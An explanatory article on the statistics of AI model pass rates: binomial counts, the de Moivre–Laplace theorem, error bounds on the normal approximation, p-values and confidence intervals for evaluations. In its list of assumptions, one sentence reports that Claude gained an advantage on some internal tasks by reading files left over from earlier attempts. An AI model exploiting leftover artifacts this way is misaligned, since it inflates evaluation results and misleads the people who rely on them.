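# When the pass rate of an AI model can be treated as normally distributed

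## Pass rates, binomial counts and the normal curve

The pass rate of an AI model is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. Evaluators estimate it by running the model many times and marking each attempt pass or fail. Repeating the experiment would usually give a slightly different estimate. To work out how much the estimate would vary, most evaluators treat the number of passes as if it followed the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve determined by a mean and a standard deviation. They justify this with the de Moivre–Laplace theorem, an eighteenth-century result about coin tosses. The theorem applies to AI models only to the extent that repeated runs of a model behave like repeated tosses of the same coin.

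### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in an answer changes the probabilities for the tokens after it, so two runs of the same prompt can produce quite different answers.

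A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Users of some recent models can't lower the temperature at all. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the settings that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores.

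The variation is large enough to matter for published scores. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points.

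A grader marks each run as a pass or a fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader is a suite of software tests, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already worked. Other graders compare the answer with a reference string or ask a second model to judge it. The choice of grader can affect the pass rate as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark on which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score was 95%.

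A success probability therefore depends on the agent, its surroundings, the grader and the task. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) hold the first three fixed, so each task has one success probability p, which is fixed but unknown. Repeating the task can change the outcome but not p. The same agent may have p = 0.9 on one task and 0.5 on another.

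### From one run to a count

A Bernoulli trial is a random experiment with two outcomes, success with probability p and failure with probability 1 − p. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The mean score is then p. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

(1 − p)² · p + p² · (1 − p) = p(1 − p).

The variance of a single pass/fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model passes. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1, because a model that always fails or always passes gets the same result every time.

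Now run the model n times and let X be the number of passes. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so any particular sequence with k passes and n − k failures has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). There are C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) such sequences, and adding them up gives the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k).

With p = 0.9 and three runs, for example, the chance of exactly two passes is 3 × 0.81 × 0.1, or 0.243.

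The mean and variance of X need no such counting. X is a sum of n trials, and means add, so its mean is np. Variances of independent quantities also add, so its variance is np(1 − p), and its standard deviation, sigma, is the square root of that. The pass rate is X divided by n, which divides the standard deviation by n as well:

standard error of the pass rate = √(np(1 − p)) / n = √(p(1 − p) / n).

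The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repetitions of the whole experiment. It is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

If a model attempts one coding task 50 times and passes the tests 45 times, its observed pass rate is 0.90. The formula for sigma uses the true pass rate p, which the evaluator doesn't know, so evaluators usually substitute the observed rate. This gives a sigma of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042, or about 2.1 passes out of 50. The substitution is a separate approximation from the normal curve, and it can be inaccurate even where the curve fits well.

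All of this rests on four assumptions.

- **The evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance.** Someone who runs a model until its first pass will always record exactly one pass, whatever p is, and that count isn't binomial.
- **Every run has the same p.** A model update halfway through the experiment breaks this.
- **The runs are independent**, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't alter the chances in another. Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage on some internal tasks by reading files left over from earlier attempts.
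- **The marking rule stays put.** An evaluator who reads the first twenty failures and then relaxes the grader has mixed two different success probabilities in one count.

A grader that is itself a language model can give different verdicts on the same answer. If its randomness is independent from run to run, the number of passes can still be binomial, with p as the probability that the model gives an answer that the grader passes.

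### The de Moivre–Laplace theorem

Before computers, binomial probabilities were laborious to calculate. Abraham de Moivre, a French mathematician living in London, found an easier way to approximate them, and on 12 November 1733 he gave some friends a seven-page Latin pamphlet about it. His English version appeared in 1738, in the second edition of *The Doctrine of Chances*.

Labouriau (2026) retraces de Moivre's argument in *From Coefficients to Distributions*. De Moivre began with n tosses of a fair coin (p = 1/2) and compared the chance that the number of heads is l away from n/2 with the chance that it is exactly n/2. For large n, the ratio is close to exp(−2l²/n), which has the shape of the bell curve. The curve's height depended on a constant that de Moivre could only approximate with a slowly converging series, until his friend James Stirling identified it as √(2π). De Moivre could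 then replace a long sum of binomial terms with an area under the curve.

In *On the Law of Normal Probability*, De Moivre works through an example of 3,600 coin tosses, for which the standard deviation is 30. He calculates the probability of between 1,770 and 1,830 heads as 0.682688, the figure that later textbooks give as "68% within one standard deviation". He also gives the exponent for unequal chances, which in modern notation is −l² / (2np(1 − p)).

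In its modern form the theorem concerns the standardised count, the number of passes minus its mean, divided by sigma. Fix any p strictly between 0 and 1. As the number of runs grows, the probability that the standardised count falls between two numbers a and b approaches the area under the standard normal curve between them:

P( a ≤ (X − np) / √(np(1 − p)) ≤ b ) → Φ(b) − Φ(a) as n → ∞.

Here Φ(x) is the area to the left of x under the curve e^(−x²/2) / √(2π). The pass rate is the count divided by n, so the same limit holds for it, with p as the mean and the standard error in place of sigma.

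Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the formula again in 1812 by a different method, as *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018) recounts, so it is named after him as well. In 1810 he had reached a much more general result, that the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal almost regardless of how each one is distributed. Shafer (2026), in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, notes that Georg Pólya gave this result its present name, the central limit theorem, only in 1920. De Moivre's earlier result is the special case in which every quantity is 0 or 1, and it was the first case to be discovered.

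The theorem describes what happens as n grows without end at one fixed p, so it gives no error for 50 runs or any other finite number. Draper and Guo (2021) start from this gap in *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem*, and Mattner (2025), in *Teachable Normal Approximations to Binomial and Related Probabilities or Confidence Bounds*, calls the bare limit "hardly interpretable in any practically meaningful way". Mattner objects partly because the convergence isn't uniform in p, which means that no single n is large enough for every p. For example, a model with p = 0.9999 will pass all of 1,000 runs about nine times in ten, so the distribution of its pass count looks nothing like a bell curve. The size of the error depends on n and p together, so De Moivre's report that his rule was "tolerably accurate" at 100 tosses of a fair coin may not hold for other values of p.

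### Intervals and tests

Evaluators mostly want the normal curve for two jobs: putting a range around a pass rate, and checking a claim about it.

A confidence interval is a range that the evaluator computes from the data by a fixed method. The method's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which its interval contains the true value. The usual method, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for language models, takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of the area under a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For 45 passes in 50 runs, this gives 0.90 ± 0.083, or roughly 0.82 to 0.98. The 95% is the method's intended coverage over many repetitions, not the probability that p lies between 0.82 and 0.98. If the normal curve fits badly, the actual coverage may be well below 95%.

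A test starts from a null hypothesis, a specific claim that the data might contradict. Suppose an older model is known to pass this coding task 80% of the time, and the evaluator wants to know whether the new one is better. The null hypothesis is that the new model's p is also 0.80. The p-value, which is different from p, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If p is 0.80, the binomial formula gives a probability of 0.048 for 45 or more passes in 50 runs. The evaluator chooses a threshold beforehand, called the significance level, which is commonly 0.05. A p-value at or below it counts as grounds to reject the null hypothesis, so 0.048 is just low enough at the 0.05 level.

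The result qualifies only because the evaluator was looking for improvement. If the evaluator had asked whether the new model was *different*, 35 or fewer passes would have counted as equally extreme, and the p-value would have been 0.109. Evaluators therefore have to choose the direction of a test before the runs. Neither p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

These terms date from the twentieth century, but Shafer shows that the methods are much older. In 1826 Joseph Fourier published a table for the Paris statistics bureau that included the distance from the mean that a normal variable exceeds one time in twenty, which is 1.96 standard deviations. In 1830 Siméon-Denis Poisson used Laplace's theory to decide whether chance could explain why the ratio of boys to girls differed between legitimate and illegitimate births in France. Some French statisticians thought such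 calculations ridiculous, and Shafer asks in what sense the roughly ten million births in Poisson's data were a random sample from anything larger.

### One question many times, or many questions once

Shafer's question applies to AI benchmarks too. Another evaluator might also report 45 passes out of 50, but from 50 different questions, each run once. The pass rate is again 0.90, with a standard error of 0.042. People often mistakenly interpret the two results the same way.

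Fifty runs of one coding task share a single p, so the theorem applies directly, but it supports a conclusion about that task only. The 50 questions in the benchmark have probably all different success probabilities, and the number of correct answers is binomial only if we also assume that the questions are independent random draws from some large population. Drawing a question and running it once is then a single Bernoulli trial whose success probability is the population average. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, a model has p = 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks in a population and p = 0.8 on the rest, so a run on a randomly drawn task succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If every run uses a newly drawn task, the number of successes is exactly binomial with p = 0.35, however much the tasks vary in difficulty.

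Miller states this assumption openly, treating benchmark questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". Hardly any benchmarks were built that way. Milletarì and Kundu also state the assumption openly, and add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

An evaluator may also care only about the 50 questions on the list. The evaluator then wants to estimate the model's average success probability on exactly those questions (the fixed-benchmark target) rather than over the wider population of questions (the new-question target). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. One score can estimate either, but NIST's *New Report* on AI evaluation statistics warns that the standard error from the simple formula is valid for new questions and too large for the fixed list, where the choice of questions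 adds no randomness.

Published error bars follow both conventions. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) uses 30 problems with 48 answers to each, and its standard error on the average score covers only the randomness of the answers, not how the score would change with a different set of problems. The error bars in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reflect variation across problems, so bars of the same length in the two papers would mean different things. As the number of independent runs per problem grows, an error bar for the fixed list shrinks toward zero, while one for new questions levels off at a value that depends on how many problems there are and how much they differ. Only adding more problems will lower that value.

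## How far the binomial count departs from the normal curve

Suppose a model fails a coding task with probability 0.1 and an evaluator runs it 50 times, so that 5 runs fail on average. The binomial formula gives a probability of 0.616 for 5 failures or fewer. The normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.5, since half of its area lies below its mean. By the de Moivre–Laplace theorem, this gap closes as the number of runs grows, but at 50 runs it is still nearly 12 percentage points.

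Most of the gap arises because the count is a whole number. The probability of exactly 5 failures is 0.185, and "5 or fewer" includes all of it, whereas the normal curve gives each individual value a probability of zero. The rest comes from skewness, which a binomial distribution has unless p is one half. Here the number of failures can fall at most 5 below its mean but can rise up to 45 above it, so the distribution has a longer right tail.

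### Rounding and skewness

The number of failures is also binomial, so the formulas below apply to it when p is the failure probability. In them, x = (k − np) / σ is the distance of a count k from its mean, in standard deviations, and φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at x.

The graph of P(X ≤ k) is flat between whole numbers and jumps at each k by the probability of exactly k, which is about φ(x)/σ. Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018) prove in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* that this estimate is off by less than 0.516/σ². The normal distribution function Φ rises smoothly and, skewness aside, crosses each jump near the middle. The rounding error is therefore about φ(x)/(2σ), with the binomial probability above the normal curve at the top of each jump and below it just before the jump.

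Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and for a binomial count it equals (1 − 2p)/σ. Its effect on the distribution function is smooth. With both terms included,

P(X ≤ k) ≈ Φ(x) + φ(x) / (2σ) + (1 − 2p)(1 − x²)φ(x) / (6σ),

and what remains is of order 1/σ². When p is below one half, the skewness term is positive within one standard deviation of the mean and negative further out. For the 50 runs above, at exactly 5 failures, the rounding term is 0.094 and the skewness term is 0.025. They raise the normal curve's 0.5 to 0.619, close to the exact 0.616.

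Both terms are largest at the mean, where they add up to (1/2 + |1 − 2p|/6) / (√(2π)·σ). The skewness part, |1 − 2p|/6, is at most 1/6, so rounding accounts for at least three quarters of the largest error for any p.

Peyré (2026), in *Different convergence rates in the central limit theorem*, isolates the rounding error by comparing two sums with no skewness, one of fair coin tosses and one of draws from a continuous uniform distribution. Peyré measures the area between each sum's distribution function and the normal one, which is about 1/(2√n) for the coin tosses and about 0.0755/n for the uniform draws. At n = 100, these areas are about 0.05 and less than 0.001. The count from a pass/fail grader therefore has a rounding error even at p = 1/2, because its distribution function rises in steps. A symmetric score on a continuous scale would avoid this error.

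### Guaranteed limits on the error

The expansion is good for seeing where the error comes from, but it carries no guarantee at a given n. Andrew Berry in 1941 and Carl-Gustav Esseen in 1942 independently proved a result that does. The Berry–Esseen theorem covers sums of n independent quantities with the same distribution, and limits the error of the normal approximation at every threshold to

C · β / √n,

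where β is the average cubed absolute distance of one quantity from its mean, in standard deviations, and C is a constant. For a single pass/fail run, β works out as (p² + (1 − p)²) / √(p(1 − p)), so the limit becomes C · (p² + (1 − p)²) / σ.

Esseen showed in 1956 that the constant C can't be smaller than (3 + √10) / (6√(2π)), or about 0.4097, because the error comes arbitrarily close to the limit set by this value when p is about 0.42 and n is large. *The optimal Berry-Esseen constant in the binomial case* (Schulz, 2016) proves that this value is enough for pass/fail runs at every n. Zolotukhin and colleagues reached almost the same number by using a supercomputer to calculate the error for every n up to 500,000 on a fine grid of values of p. For sums of other quantities, the smallest constant proved for all n is 0.4690, according to the online table *The Berry–Esseen constant*. *The Berry-Esseen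 Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that Esseen's value also works for those sums once n passes a fixed threshold of about 2·exp(10^17).

An evaluator can use a simpler form. In the February 2026 version of the paper on teachable approximations, Mattner shows that for every n and every p strictly between 0 and 1:

- the error in a one-sided probability, such as P(X ≤ k) or P(X ≥ k), is at most 0.3190/σ;
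- the error in the probability of an interval is at most 0.6379/σ, since an interval has two ends and each contributes its own error.

If the runs are independent but have different success probabilities, as when each run uses a different question from a fixed list, the one-sided limit rises only to 0.3440/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the number of successful runs.

The worst error in a one-sided probability cannot shrink faster than 1/σ. A whole-number count with standard deviation σ has at least one value whose probability is 1/√(1 + 12σ²) or more. The distribution function jumps by that probability at that value, so a continuous curve must miss the top or bottom of the jump by at least half its height. For every binomial count, the worst error is therefore at least 1/(2√(1 + 12σ²)), which is about 0.144/σ when σ is large. So the worst error lies between roughly 0.144/σ and 0.319/σ,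 and halving it takes about four times as many runs.

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs at p = 0.9999, σ is only 0.32, so the normal curve must be wrong by at least 0.34 somewhere. Its actual error for the chance of no failures is 0.53. (A Poisson distribution fits such counts far better.)

Evaluators who know that p isn't extreme can use tighter limits. For p between one third and two thirds, Schulz proved that the one-sided error is at most (1/2 + |p − 1/2|/3) / (√(2π)·σ). This is exactly the sum of the largest rounding and skewness terms, so it can't be tightened for large n. At p = 1/2 it reduces to 1/√(2πn). *On the normal approximation to symmetric binomial distributions* (Hipp and Mattner, 2007) had already established that this is the best possible limit of this form. With 100 runs it comes to 0.0399. The actual worst error is 0.0398, because the probability of 50 passes or fewer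 is 0.5398 and the normal curve gives 0.5.

The table shows how many runs it takes to reduce the worst one-sided error to 0.01. The middle column uses the tightest of these limits at each p, and the last column uses only the rounding and skewness terms.

| Success probability | Runs that guarantee an error of at most 0.01 | Runs at which the leading terms predict 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 (Hipp and Mattner) | 1,600 |
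| 0.7 | 2,700 (Schulz) | 2,400 |
| 0.9 | 11,300 (Mattner) | 7,100 |
| 0.99 | 103,000 (Mattner) | 71,000 |

The figures in the middle column are guarantees, and the actual error is often smaller. In the opening example, Mattner's limit is 0.150 and the actual error is 0.116. The limits also apply to the worst threshold, which is usually near the mean, and the absolute error is much lower further out. Still, few evaluators will run one task 1,600 times, let alone 103,000, so they need a better approximation more than a larger sample.

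### The continuity correction

The cheapest improvement is to move the threshold by half a unit. Imagine adding to the count X a random number U, drawn uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2. This spreads the probability of each whole number evenly over the unit interval around it, which removes the steps. For a whole number k, X is at most k exactly when X + U is at most k + 1/2. So P(X ≤ k) is also the value, at k + 1/2, of a distribution function without jumps, and a smooth curve can follow that much more closely. (He and Cheng use the same device in their proof.) The continuity correction is therefore

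P(X ≤ k) ≈ Φ( (k + 1/2 − np) / σ ).

For the probability of at least k, the area starts at k − 1/2 instead.

If a model passes half the time, the probability that it passes 45 to 55 of 100 runs, inclusive, is 0.7287. The area under the normal curve from 45 to 55 is 0.6827, which is 4.6 percentage points too low. The area from 44.5 to 55.5 is 0.7287, which is within 0.0001 of the binomial probability.

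De Moivre left out the same half unit when he calculated 0.682688 as the probability of 1,770 to 1,830 heads. The corrected value is 0.6907 if both endpoints are counted and 0.6746 if neither is. His figure was therefore accurate to six decimals as an area under the curve, but only to about two as the probability of that many heads.

For p = 1/2, the error after the correction is at most 0.068/n for any interval probability and half that for a one-sided probability, according to a theorem from Patrick van Nerven's 2024 thesis that Mattner reports. The bound falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. At 100 runs, the limit for intervals is 0.0007, compared with 0.08 before the correction.

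Mattner adds that there is no simple analogue for other values of p. This is because shifting the threshold removes the rounding term from the expansion but leaves the skewness term, which is still of order 1/σ. In the example of 50 runs with a failure probability of 0.1, the correction raises the estimated probability of 5 failures or fewer from 0.5 to 0.593, while the exact value is 0.616. This removes most of the error, but the remaining error of about 2 percentage points shrinks only slowly as runs are added.

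An evaluator can add the skewness term back, with x now measured from the shifted threshold:

P(X ≤ k) ≈ Φ(x) + (1 − 2p)(1 − x²)φ(x) / (6σ), where x = (k + 1/2 − np) / σ.

Bobkov and Ulyanov call a normal curve with this adjustment the Chebyshev–Edgeworth correction. In the same example, the adjusted curve gives 0.6162, and the exact value is 0.6161.

J. V. Uspensky gave an explicit error limit for this formula in 1937. As Zolotukhin and colleagues restate it, the error in an interval probability is at most (0.13 + 0.18·|1 − 2p|)/σ² + e^(−3σ/2) when σ² is above 25. Neammanee (2005), in *A refinement of normal approximation to Poisson binomial*, simplified the limit to 0.1618/σ² for σ² of at least 100. With p = 0.9, that condition requires at least 1,112 runs. At 1,112 runs the limit is 0.0016, compared with 0.064 for the plain normal curve. The 50 runs in the example have a σ² of 4.5, which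 is too small for either result, so the near-perfect match there is encouraging, but neither result guarantees it.

Noel Cressie proposed a refined continuity correction in 1978. *An improvement of Tusnády’s inequality in the bulk* (Ouimet, 2020) proved a version that holds at finite n, not just in the limit.

### Small probabilities in the tails

All of these limits apply to the absolute error, which is the difference between two probabilities. This is the wrong measure for a significance test, because a p-value is usually a small tail probability, and an error of 0.01 can be larger than the p-value itself.

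Suppose an older version of a model fails a task in 5% of runs, and a new version fails in 12 of 100 runs. To test whether the new version is worse, the evaluator takes as the null hypothesis that its failure probability is still 0.05. Under that hypothesis, the number of failures has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.18, and the p-value is the probability of 12 or more failures.

| Method | One-sided p-value |
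|---|---|
| Exact binomial sum | 0.0043 |
| Normal curve with continuity correction | 0.0014 |
| Normal curve without correction | 0.0007 |

The corrected normal value differs from the exact one by only 0.003, far less than the 0.146 that Mattner's limit allows for the uncorrected curve. But the approximate p-value is a third of the exact one, even though np is 5, which meets a common rule of thumb for using the normal curve.

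At a significance level of 0.05, the normal approximation's error doesn't change the test's conclusion, but it matters at the stricter levels that evaluators should use when they monitor many tasks. With 25 tasks, a standard way to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% is to flag a task only when its p-value is at most 0.05/25, or 0.002. At that level, the corrected normal test flags a task with 12 failures and the exact test doesn't. If nothing has changed and the tasks are independent, the normal test will raise at least one false alarm about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

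In the other tail, the normal curve errs in the opposite direction and overstates the probability. If the new version fails none of its 100 runs, the exact probability of that result under the null hypothesis is 0.95^100, or 0.0059. The corrected normal curve gives 0.0195, which is more than three times as large. When failures are rare, a normal test therefore overstates the evidence that a model has got worse and understates the evidence that it has improved. The skewness errors at the two ends of an interval centred on the mean largely cancel, so a normal approximation can get the total probability about right even when it is wrong in each tail.

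Adding the skewness term helps with the 12 failures, raising the p-value to 0.0040. But it isn't safe in general, because for a model with a failure probability of 0.1, the same formula gives a negative probability, −0.0003, of no failures in 100 runs.

The underlying trouble is that the two tails shrink at different rates. The normal tail falls off roughly as e^(−x²/2). The binomial tail falls off roughly as e^(−nH), where

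H(u, p) = u·ln(u/p) + (1 − u)·ln((1 − u)/(1 − p))

measures how far an observed rate u is from p. Near the mean, nH and x²/2 almost agree, which is why the normal curve works there. For 12 failures in 100 they are 3.77 and 5.16, and that difference in the exponent is a factor of four.

This suggests keeping the normal distribution function but feeding it a different number. Let z(k) be the square root of 2n·H(k/n, p), with a minus sign if k/n is below p. Serov and Zubkov (2012), in *A full proof of universal inequalities for the distribution function*, show that

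Φ(z(k)) ≤ P(X ≤ k) ≤ Φ(z(k + 1))

for every n, every p strictly between 0 and 1 and every k from 1 to n − 2, with exact formulas taking over at the ends of the range. There is no minimum sample size. D. Alfers and H. Dinges had published an equivalent result in 1984, but Serov and Zubkov found it little known, hard to read and incomplete in its proofs.

Their own proof holds k fixed and varies p. P(X ≤ k) minus the upper limit is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. In between, the slope of this difference changes sign only once, from negative to positive, so the difference falls below zero and rises back to zero without becoming positive. The lower limit follows by exchanging passes and failures.

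For the 12 failures, z(12) is 2.75 and z(11) is 2.39, compared with 3.21 standard deviations in the plain normal test. These two z values put the p-value between 0.0030 and 0.0083. The exact value of 0.0043 is within that range, but the corrected normal value of 0.0014 is below it, so the evaluator can tell that the corrected value is too small without knowing the exact one. The range is fairly wide because one more failure changes the probability a great deal this far into the tail, and Serov and Zubkov warn that the ratio between their two limits can be large there. The limits are enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.01 level, but not to determine whether it can be rejected at 0.005. For that, the evaluator has to add up the binomial terms, which takes a computer no noticeable time at 100 runs.

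## Confidence intervals for one pass rate

An evaluator testing whether a model's success probability, p, is 0.80 can calculate the standard error from 0.80. An evaluator calculating a confidence interval has no such value to use, because p is unknown. Interval methods handle this in different ways, and the difference often matters more than whether they use the normal curve or exact binomial probabilities.

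### The Wald interval

Write p̂ for the observed pass rate, X/n. By the de Moivre–Laplace theorem,

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p) / n)

holds with a probability of about 95% when z is 1.96. The evaluator knows p̂ and n, but the unknown p appears on both sides. The Wald interval removes it from the right-hand side by putting p̂ in its place:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

Laplace had published this interval by 1812, and most textbooks still use it. The central limit theorem does not by itself justify substituting p̂ for p in the standard error. The error this introduces vanishes as the number of runs grows, because p̂ approaches p (the formal result is Slutsky's theorem), but it is substantial at 50 runs, because the same count determines both the centre of the interval and its width.

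If a model has p = 0.9, the true standard error over 50 runs is 0.042. If the model happens to pass 48 times, the estimated standard error is only 0.028, and the interval runs from 0.906 to 1.014. This interval misses the true value and includes impossible values above 1. If the model passes 42 times, the estimated standard error is 0.052. The interval is therefore shortest after a lucky result, when it has to extend further below the estimate to include the true value.

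The Wald interval contains 0.9 for any count from 40 to 47 passes. Those counts have a total probability of 0.879, so the nominal 95% interval has an actual coverage of 88%. The whole interval lies above 0.9 in 11.2% of experiments and below it in 0.9%, so when the Wald interval misses a good model's true pass rate, it is usually too high.

### The Wilson interval

In 1927 the American statistician Edwin B. Wilson left p where it was and solved the inequality. Squaring both sides and collecting the powers of p gives

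(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is a parabola in p that opens upwards, so the inequality holds between its two roots. The quadratic formula gives them as

[2np̂ + z² ± z · √(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)] / (2(n + z²)).

For 45 passes in 50 runs, np̂ is 45 and z² is 3.84, so the limits are (93.84 ± 9.16) / 107.68, or 0.786 and 0.957. The observed 0.90 is 1.96 standard errors from each limit, where the standard error is 0.058 if p is 0.786 and 0.029 if p is 0.957. The interval extends twice as far below 0.90 as above it because the standard error is twice as large at the lower limit.

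The midpoint is (X + z²/2) / (n + z²), which is 0.871 here. Since z² is close to 4, this is almost the pass rate after adding two passes and two failures to the data.

The Wilson interval contains the true p exactly when p̂ is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is calculated from the true p. Its coverage is therefore the probability that the theorem approximates, and Mattner's limit on the error of an interval probability applies directly. For the model with p = 0.9, the interval contains p for any count from 41 to 49 passes, so its coverage is 0.970.

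The Wald interval's position is a larger fault than its length. It is centred on p̂, while the Wilson interval is shifted towards one half. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026), which deals with the difference between two proportions, shows that Wald intervals are shorter on average than intervals built from the true standard error, and that this lowers their coverage. For one pass rate, the estimated variance averages 1 − 1/n times the true variance. With 50 runs and p = 0.9, the average Wald interval is about 3% too short, which by itself would reduce the coverage of a normal estimate only from 95% to 94%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, note that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever p̂ lies between 0.15 and 0.85.

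### Three more intervals

The Agresti–Coull interval makes this shift but keeps the simpler Wald formula. It is the Wald interval calculated after adding z²/2 passes and z²/2 failures to the data. It has the same midpoint as Wilson's interval and is never shorter. At the 95% level, z²/2 is about 1.92, which Agresti and Coull suggest rounding to 2. No theorem guarantees 95% coverage at every p, but Agresti and Coull calculated that the rounded version's coverage never falls below 0.92 with more than 10 runs.

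The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve, which is why statisticians call it "exact". Its lower limit is the p at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of passes is 0.025, and its upper limit is the p at which the probability of getting at most that number is 0.025. For 45 passes in 50 runs, the limits are 0.782 and 0.967. If the count is binomial, the interval's coverage is at least 95% for every n and p, and it is usually higher, sometimes by a lot.

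The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis describes uncertainty about p with a *prior* distribution before the runs, then updates it with the data to obtain a *posterior* distribution. The prior is usually a beta distribution, which is defined on the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. After X passes in n runs, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(X + a, n − X + b) posterior. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 1/2, and the 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. Given that prior, p lies inside the interval with probability 95%, which cannot be said of an ordinary confidence interval. However, the Jeffreys interval has no guaranteed minimum coverage over repeated experiments.

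| Method | 95% interval for 45 of 50 | Width | Coverage at n = 50, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.817 to 0.983 | 0.166 | 0.879 |
| Wilson | 0.786 to 0.957 | 0.170 | 0.970 |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.782 to 0.961 | 0.179 | 0.970 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.782 to 0.967 | 0.185 | 0.970 |
| Jeffreys | 0.795 to 0.961 | 0.166 | 0.942 |

The Wald and Jeffreys intervals have the same width here, but very different coverage.

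The choice of interval can also change a conclusion. In the earlier comparison with an older model that passed 80% of the time, the two-sided exact test gave a p-value of 0.109, so the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level. The Wald interval excludes 0.80, which would suggest a significant difference. The other four intervals include 0.80, in agreement with the exact test.

### Why coverage jumps up and down

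Most users of the Wald interval expect its coverage to settle towards 95% as n grows, with trouble only when n is small or p is extreme. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that both beliefs are wrong. They calculated the coverage exactly, without simulation, and found jumps such as these:

| Success probability | Runs | Coverage of the 95% Wald interval |
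|---|---|---|
| 0.106 | 100 | 0.952 |
| 0.107 | 100 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.951 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.919 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 0.946 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 0.928 |
| 0.005 | 591 | 0.945 |
| 0.005 | 592 | 0.792 |

Coverage jumps as the true pass rate p changes because n runs can produce only n + 1 different pass counts, and therefore only n + 1 intervals. The coverage at a given p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p. When p moves past the end of one of those intervals, the coverage loses that count's entire probability at once.

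With 100 runs, for example, the Wald interval for 6 passes ends at 0.1065, so it contains 0.106 but not 0.107. A model with p = 0.107 passes exactly 6 times in about 4.3% of experiments, which accounts for the fall in coverage from 0.952 to 0.911. Coverage can also drop when n changes and p stays fixed. At p = 0.005, the interval for a single pass ends just above 0.005 with 591 runs and just below it with 592. A single pass has a probability of 0.153, so the extra run lowers coverage by 15 percentage points.

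No method that always gives the same interval for the same count can avoid these jumps. For 40 runs at p = 0.5, the Wald interval contains the true value for 15 to 25 passes, so its coverage is 0.919. The Wilson interval also contains it for 14 and 26 passes, which raises the coverage to 0.96. A method that treats passes and failures alike must give intervals that contain the true value for both of those counts or for neither, so its coverage here can't get any closer to 0.95. The Wilson interval's coverage fluctuates around 0.95 for most values of p, while the Wald interval's fluctuates around a lower value. The jumps shrink slowly, in proportion to 1/σ.

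The Wald interval does worse at higher confidence levels. Brown and colleagues found that the nominal 99% interval has an average coverage of only 88.3% with 20 runs, and that with 45 runs or fewer its coverage is below 99% for every value of p.

### Why the textbook conditions don't help

Brown and colleagues looked up the conditions that 11 popular textbooks attach to the Wald interval. Some require np and n(1 − p) to be at least 5, or at least 10. Others set the same thresholds for np(1 − p), or apply them to the observed numbers of passes and failures. One condition is that n be "quite large".

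An evaluator can't check a condition on p without knowing p. A condition on the observed counts is easy to check, but meeting it doesn't show that the method has good coverage, because coverage depends on all the results that a given p could produce.

Even if the evaluator knew that np and n(1 − p) were large enough, the interval's coverage could still fall below its nominal level. The model with p = 0.9 and 50 runs has np = 45 and n(1 − p) = 5, which meets the weaker threshold, but its coverage is 0.879. With p = 0.5 and 40 runs, np(1 − p) is exactly 10, which meets even the stricter threshold, but the coverage is 0.919.

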